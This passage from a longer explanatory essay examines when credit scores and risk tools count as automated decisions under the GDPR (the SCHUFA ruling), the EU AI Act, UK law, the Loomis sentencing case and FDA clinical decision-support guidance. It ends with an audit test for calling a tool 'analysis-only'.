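Under European Union data protection law, a credit score itself counts as a decision if the lender relies on it strongly. The EU's AI Act treats credit-scoring systems as high-risk regardless of how lenders use them. The British test is whether a person played a meaningful part in the decision. None of these rules depends on whether the loan officer sees a number, a colour or an instruction.

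### Article 22 in plain terms

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made about a person without human involvement. It applies only when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

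An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

Lawyers worried for years about the word "solely" in Article 22, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by the British barristers' chambers Cloisters. If one employee's click were enough to make a decision partly human, a lender could easily avoid the article.

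### The SCHUFA case

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In that case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, a lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

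SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In the four-stage model, this means claiming that its role ended at information analysis. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a person's chance of repaying a loan. SCHUFA made that calculation automatically, and the effect on the person was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. A score is therefore an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

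Under this reasoning, a score rests solely on automated processing even if a bank employee reads every application, because no employee helped to calculate it. The employee's review can affect the agency's legal position only by showing that the bank did not rely strongly on the score.

The CJEU wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain how it reached the score. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The other safeguards in Article 22 also wouldn't apply to the score, even though it had largely determined the outcome of the application.

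The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. An agency whose scores play a determining role must qualify for one of the three exceptions. A bank can rely on the contract exception more easily than an agency can, because the agency usually has no contract with the loan applicant.

### What could prove strong reliance?

The judgment does not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It refers to a bank that "draws strongly" on a score, to a score that plays a "determining role", and to refusals in "almost all cases". These phrases could describe different degrees of reliance. A score might strongly influence how a bank assesses every application but determine the result only in close ones.

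Suppose a bank receives 200 applications with scores below its cutoff and refuses 196 of them, or 98 per cent, which resembles what the Wiesbaden court described. If, without the scores, its staff would have refused 150 of the 200 because of low incomes or large debts, the scores caused 46 additional refusals.

The bank could argue that in most of the refusals its staff agreed with the score rather than deferred to it. An applicant could reply that the staff never considered incomes or debts once they saw a low score, so the score determined all 196 refusals in practice. The applicant seems to have the better argument, since Article 22 concerns how an organisation reached a decision as well as whether the result would have been different. The CJEU has not had to choose between these readings.

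A written policy of refusing everyone below a cutoff, or software that closes those applications automatically, would be strong evidence of reliance on the score. Without such a rule, a regulator could check how long staff spend on each file, what else they read and whether they have the authority to approve someone with a low score. A sharp rise in refusals just below the cutoff would also suggest reliance. The best test would be to withhold the score from some files at random, much as Paravisini and Schoar did at a Colombian bank.

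Applicants have almost none of this evidence. They know their own result, and perhaps their score, but not what happened to other people with similar scores. The lender has those records, so a regulator that can demand them is in a much better position to prove strong reliance.

It is also unsettled how the test applies when a bank combines scores from several agencies and no single score decides the result. The test is also difficult to apply when a bank calculates its own score and has an employee review it. The gap that worried the CJEU arose in a case involving three parties, whereas a bank that built its own model should be able to explain that model.

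### Objections to the test

According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA's basic objection was that any harm to the applicant came from the lender's independent decision. The objection has some merit, because calling the score a decision makes the agency responsible for a refusal that also depended on the lender's decision threshold, which the agency did not choose.

The test also makes an agency's legal position depend on how its customers use the score. The same score could be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a cutoff but not at a bank that uses it as a minor check, and the agency might not know how each bank uses it. The right to human intervention is also awkward to apply, because an agency employee can correct wrong data but can't grant the loan.

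Defenders of the judgment can answer that the agency chose to sell scores for use in lending decisions. It can ask customers how they use the scores and set conditions in its contracts. It is also the only party that knows how the scores work. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply falls on the agency as well as the lender, so the lender is not automatically free of responsibility.

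The CJEU had to interpret the GDPR as written, and the GDPR ties the clearest right to an explanation to automated decisions. The judgment is persuasive where a low score almost always leads to refusal. It is much harder to apply when lenders give the score some weight but often disagree with it. A law requiring credit agencies to explain every score would have closed much of the gap in the right to an explanation without calling any score a decision.

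### The right to an explanation

The CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), often called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, deals with what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit standing automatically and found it insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the contract would have cost only €10 a month, and the customer's credit score was good.

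The agency must describe the "procedure and principles" it used so that the person can understand which personal data went into the result, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). If the agency claims the information includes a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which balances the competing interests. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision.

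The CJEU suggested that an agency might explain a score sufficiently by telling the person how much different personal data would have changed it. For example, the agency could say that a customer's score was 58 but would have been 71 without two missed payments. The customer could then check whether it had recorded those payments correctly. Giving the customer only a complicated formula isn't a sufficient explanation.

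That explanation would still be incomplete if the agency did not know that the phone operator accepted only customers with scores of 65 or more. The customer would know why the score was 58 but not why 58 was too low. If the agency instead sent a recommendation to refuse, it would also know the cutoff, because it would have needed one to make the recommendation.

### National courts and Germany's scoring law

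Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA test later in December 2023. The case concerned the public employment service's plan to use a tool that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their chances of finding work. Advisers would make the final decision about what support to offer. The court sent the case back to a lower court to establish how far the tool's result would determine the advisers' decisions. The test can therefore apply to a category as well as a score, and to a public body as well as a company.

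The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act regulates the use of a probability score but not its creation, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the section was compatible with the GDPR. If it isn't, and no other exception applies, a credit agency breaks the law whenever lenders rely strongly on its scores.

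In 2024 the German government proposed replacing section 31 with a new section 37a. It would have covered both the creation and the use of scores, and barred agencies from using some kinds of data, including home addresses and information from social networks. The bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended early in 2025, and left the doubts about section 31 unresolved.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

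Article 22 has not changed, but the European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One proposed change to the contract exception was meant to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

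Member states were divided over the package. An early draft from the Council, which represents their governments, dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The draft of May 2026 again included a rewrite of the article. Barczentewicz, a critic of the Council's approach, reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that this draft kept the existing "right not to be subject" wording, and with it the SCHUFA judgment's prohibition in principle.

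The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), which contains the May draft, moves the point about contracts into a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide interpretation but, unlike an article, is not binding. The recital adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The draft would also require the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, to specify criteria for decisions based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

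The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can't begin until then. The proposed clarification about contracts would make it easier for a bank to justify automated lending, but it wouldn't change the test for when an agency's score is a decision.

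### The AI Act's approach

The EU's AI Act regulates systems as well as the decisions people make with them. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A tool that only makes predictions can therefore fall under the Act, as can one that recommends an action.

Some simple scoring tools may fall outside the definition of an AI system. Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude certain basic forms of data processing and mention established uses of linear and logistic regression. Many traditional credit scorecards use logistic regression, so a lender might argue that its scorecard isn't an AI system. But that passage concerns mathematical optimisation, and it is unclear whether it covers a model that predicts how a person will behave.

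The Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit scores. Detecting financial fraud is an exception. Article 6(3) also exempts some systems on the list if they do not pose a significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of these conditions:

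- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking that an application includes payslips.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by correcting the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

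The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a credit agency cannot use the last condition, even though its scores help banks prepare their decisions. In the SCHUFA case, nobody disputed that the agency's scoring was profiling, and the AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of that term. A credit-scoring system that counts as AI is therefore high-risk even if loan officers often ignore its scores. The AI Act is easier to apply to lending than the SCHUFA test because nobody has to measure first how much lenders rely on the scores.

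The phrase "materially influencing" matters more for tools that don't profile anyone. The Commission missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. A company that relies on the exemption has to document its reasons.

Article 14 requires the designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations. Covering both is sensible because the pilots in the icing experiment did badly with wrong status information as well as wrong commands. But awareness may not prevent the bias, and a lender could formally comply with Article 14 while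 its staff overrode almost none of the system's outputs.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right could help an applicant whose bank considered a score but did not rely on it strongly. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

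These rules will have an effect later than the EU first planned. A separate part of the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Barczentewicz reports that it postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably make little practical difference to loan applicants before December 2027 either.

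### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in that version with four new articles, which have applied since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

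The new law also generally allows a British lender to make significant decisions automatically, which the old law prohibited unless the lender had a contract, consent or specific legal authority. The lender must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

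The SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account. The British and SCHUFA tests could lead to different results for the same bank. Suppose an underwriter carefully reads every file and has full authority to lend, but refuses 98 per cent of applicants with low scores. The underwriter's involvement seems meaningful, so the refusal isn't solely automated under British law. Under the SCHUFA test, the high refusal rate could still support a finding that the bank relies strongly on the agency's score.

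A person can also be meaningfully involved and still defer too much to the machine, as some raters did in the skin-cancer experiment. The British test protects people from decisions that nobody considers, but it offers less protection against this kind of deference. British ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test may become more specific.

### One lender under three laws

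A hypothetical lender operates in France and the UK and buys its risk estimates from an outside agency. One applicant has a 12 per cent chance of default. The table shows how the laws would probably apply under three arrangements, assuming the agency's software counts as AI.

| What the loan officer sees | What the lender does | SCHUFA test in France | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
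| Score: "12%" | Requires officers to refuse everyone above 10% | The score is a decision | High-risk | Solely automated |
| Category: "amber" | Has officers study each file; they refuse 45% of amber applicants | The category is probably not a decision | High-risk | Human involvement is meaningful |
| Recommendation: "refuse" | Has officers study each file; they follow 96% of such recommendations | The recommendation may be a decision | High-risk | Probably meaningful, if officers are free to disagree |

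The bare score is the clearest case of an automated decision, even though it does not specify an action, because the lender's rule at 10 per cent determines the action and the loan officer must apply it. In France, the agency would need an exception to Article 22 to supply the score, and the lender would probably need one to refuse the loan. In the UK, the lender could keep its rule as long as it provided the required safeguards.

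The recommendation is the hardest case. The 96 per cent agreement rate doesn't show how far officers defer to the agency. The agency also chose the cutoff, so it has more responsibility for the result than when it sends only a score of 12%.

The form of the output still matters as evidence. The experiments on recommendations suggest that officers might follow the agency more often if the lender replaced "amber" with "refuse", and the output could then count as a decision when it hadn't before. But the lender couldn't avoid Article 22 by replacing "refuse" with "12%" if its officers still had to refuse everyone above 10%.

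## When is it accurate to call a tool analysis-only?

A tool is analysis-only when the people who use it still choose the action, in practice as well as on paper. The same score can be analysis-only in one hospital but not in another, where a local rule requires staff to admit patients with certain scores. Written labels and warnings are poor evidence of whether users still choose the action, and the best experiment on a warning found no effect on decisions.

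### What the labels claim

"For information only" implies that a tool names no action, as "analysis-only" does. "Advisory" implies only that a person may refuse the advice, so a tool that displays "detain" can be advisory. "Decision support" is vaguer still, because it doesn't indicate whether the tool makes recommendations. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), people use the term for anything from reminders and patient summaries to diagnostic aids.

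### Risk scores at sentencing in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The background report for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high on all three of its risk scales.

Bradley (2016), writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, explained that Northpointe had designed COMPAS to give corrections staff "decisional support" in placing, managing and treating offenders. The background report on Loomis stated that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should be incarcerated, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The trial judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community,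 and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. The judge imposed sentences totaling six years in confinement and five under supervision.

The Supreme Court upheld them. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but not as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. It accepted that the score had not been determinative for Loomis because the trial judge had other "independent factors". The trial judge had also said that he used the score to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it.

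That is weak evidence that the score made no difference. Judges may not know how much a score affects them, and the Dane County commissioner's account of how he used his tool didn't fully match his decisions. The other factors also weren't fully independent of the score. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, and Loomis's assessment listed 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The trial judge cited Loomis's history and then a score based partly on that history, so he may have counted the same facts twice, as the radiologists did with the X-rays.

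The Supreme Court also required any such report containing a COMPAS assessment to include written cautions for the judge. These state that the developer keeps the tool's method secret, that the tool compares offenders with a national sample and has not been validated in Wisconsin, that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring and updating.

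### Does a warning change decisions?

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these cautions in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to judge fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the chance of reoffending, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying who reoffended. Plainer language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

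The new estimates may have stayed on the same side of participants' decision thresholds. Judges also can't tell from the cautions how far to adjust a score, or even in which direction. A judge who learns that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin has a reason to trust it less but no better estimate to use instead.

The participants were not judges, and they decided on bail rather than sentences. If the machine's advice hardly influenced their decisions, the warnings had little influence to reduce. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that a written warning keeps a score informational.

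### How the FDA separates decision support from devices

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
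- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The law expressly allows the software to make recommendations, so a vendor can't use the exclusion to prove that its tool is analysis-only.

In September 2022 the FDA interpreted the criterion on recommendations narrowly. According to Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript of the 2022 document, software could meet the criterion by listing treatment options, even in order of priority, but not by giving a single specific output, such as a risk score for a particular disease. Software that listed suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs could therefore qualify, while software that displayed an 18 per cent risk of a heart attack could not. This reverses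 the order in the four-stage model, which places the risk figure under information analysis and the list of drugs closer to decision selection.

The FDA's reason was automation bias. It thought people would be more likely to accept a tool's output without considering other information if the tool gave a single output instead of a list. That is plausible, but a list offers little protection if one item is clearly the favourite. In the skin-cancer experiment, a wrong favourite misled raters even though they could see all seven options.

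The FDA was more lenient in practice. In a webinar on its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, an official said that a separate policy spared simple calculations in routine use, including risk scores from clinical guidelines. When a participant asked about software that recommends doing nothing, the official replied that this recommendation, on its own, sounded like a single specific output or directive.

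The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency did so without seeking public comment, which is unusual for a change of this size. Software that gives a single output still fails the criterion on recommendations, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The new guidance also drops the 2022 statement about risk scores and includes a risk score among its examples of software covered by this enforcement policy, as McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* points out.

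| Output | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised list of treatments | Can be excluded | Can be excluded |
| Risk of future cardiovascular events | Device, though a separate policy spared routine calculators | Device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device, and the FDA regulates it |
| One recommended antibiotic | Device | Device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules if no other option is appropriate |
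| Sepsis alarm | Device | Device, and the FDA regulates it |

According to Faruq and Deoras's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the 24-hour prediction stays under regulation because a doctor would have too little time to review its basis. The FDA still considers urgency but has moved away from its earlier concern about single outputs. The new guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), still mentions automation bias in urgent situations but omits the earlier statement that a single output makes this bias more likely.

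The new exception is hard to apply. The National Law Review notes that the FDA hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. That criterion is especially hard to apply to risk scores, because a risk of 18 per cent isn't an option that a doctor can choose.

### A practical test

Four questions, based on evidence from courts, hospitals and lenders, can help establish who chooses the action. Neither the wording of a label nor a tool's regulatory status shows this.

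An auditor deciding whether a tool is analysis-only should check whether its output contains a cutoff, as a colour does, or a flag like the one in the hotline experiment. The auditor should also read the local policies, because the cutoff can be outside the tool. For example, the PREVENT calculator gives a person's 30-year risk of cardiovascular disease as a percentage. According to *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (2026), the American guidelines recommend statins for people aged 30 to 59 if that risk is at least 10 per cent. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) argues that clinical scores make a difference through "explicit, thresholded actions", such as recommending hospital care for a pneumonia patient with 3 or more points.

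Whether a tool is analysis-only depends partly on whether departing from its output carries a burden, such as extra time, a required explanation, as in Kentucky, or legal liability, as in mortgage lending. If the burden applies to only one of two decisions, the other becomes the default, even if it doesn't appear in the tool's output.

If decisions jump at a cutoff where risk does not, and neither altered scores nor some unrelated change at the cutoff explains the jump, people are responding to the cutoff as well as to the estimate. The absence of a jump does not rule out heavy deference, because people could defer to a percentage that has no cutoff, and their decisions would then change gradually as it rose.

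A tool may still be analysis-only if people's decisions follow its output when it is wrong, because a tool that only informs people can also mislead them, as the wrong status displays misled the pilots. A researcher can separate the effect of a category from that of false information by showing a correct percentage with the wrong colour in simulated cases. If decisions follow the colour, the category is influencing the choice of action beyond what the percentage conveys.

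An auditor can use documents and a few interviews to answer the questions about cutoffs and the burden of departing from the output. Answering the other two requires data on decisions. A tool can accurately be called analysis-only if no cutoff is tied to an action, people can depart from the output without any added burden, and the data show no sign that the output determines what people do.

### A tool that passes on form and fails on use

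Suppose a hospital buys software that estimates how likely an emergency patient with chest pain is to have a heart attack within 30 days. The screen shows a percentage and the words "For information only", with no colours, risk category or recommendation. The tool is therefore analysis-only if we judge it by the form of its output alone.

But under hospital policy, patients at 5 per cent or above should stay overnight. A doctor who wants to send one home must phone a senior colleague and write down a reason, which takes about ten minutes. Admitting a patient below 5 per cent requires neither. An auditor looks at 200 patients in each of four ranges.

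| Estimated risk | Patients admitted | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0–4.4% | 60 | 30% |
| 4.5–4.9% | 64 | 32% |
| 5.0–5.4% | 170 | 85% |
| 5.5–5.9% | 174 | 87% |

Admissions jump by 51 percentage points at 5 per cent, after allowing for the usual rise of two points from one range to the next.

The auditor then gives doctors simulated cases in which the software has misread a blood test and shows a risk of 6 per cent instead of 3. The correct result is in the patient's notes. Doctors admit 26 per cent of these patients when the software shows the correct risk. With the wrong figure, they admit 38 per cent if the auditor tells them that the overnight policy doesn't apply, and 80 per cent if it does. Believing a wrong number therefore adds 12 percentage points, and the policy adds another 42.

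The software fails the test in this hospital, mostly because of a rule that its developer didn't write. The same software might pass in a hospital without that rule. This hospital could drop the rule, but it might have good reasons to keep it, such as a shortage of experienced doctors at night. In that case it should replace "For information only" with "Patients at 5 per cent or above stay overnight unless a senior doctor is consulted".

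### Should the label describe design or use?

A developer could object that a label should describe what the software was designed to do. One company may sell the same product to a hundred hospitals and can't control their policies. If the label depended on use, it could become false after the sale, and the developer would be responsible for other people's decisions. Buyers also need a description they can check before they have any data. The FDA's approach partly supports this objection, since it is based on what a product is intended to do. Critics of the SCHUFA judgment similarly complained that it made an agency's legal position depend on its customers.

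A developer can accurately state that its software "displays a probability and names no action". But "for information only" also implies something about how people use the probability, which only the organisation using the tool can find out. The developer and the organisation should therefore make separate statements. A hospital, for example, should not repeat the developer's description as if it were a finding about its own doctors.

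Developers also have more influence over use than the objection suggests. Like credit agencies, they can set conditions for their customers. They also decide which uses to promote, and they can't fairly say that a use they advertise is outside their control. After the Loomis ruling, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announced that the state could continue to use COMPAS "to aid judges with sentencing decisions", although Northpointe had designed it to support corrections staff. The makers of the Public Safety Assessment, by contrast, renamed their matrix and limited it to conditions of release.

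A use-based label is harder for small organisations to justify. A rural court may have too few cases near a cutoff to detect a jump in decisions, and a small clinic may be unable to run simulations. They can still check whether the tool has cutoffs and whether departing from its output is harder than following it. If they find neither, they could say that the tool "is designed to inform decisions, and we have not measured its effect on them".
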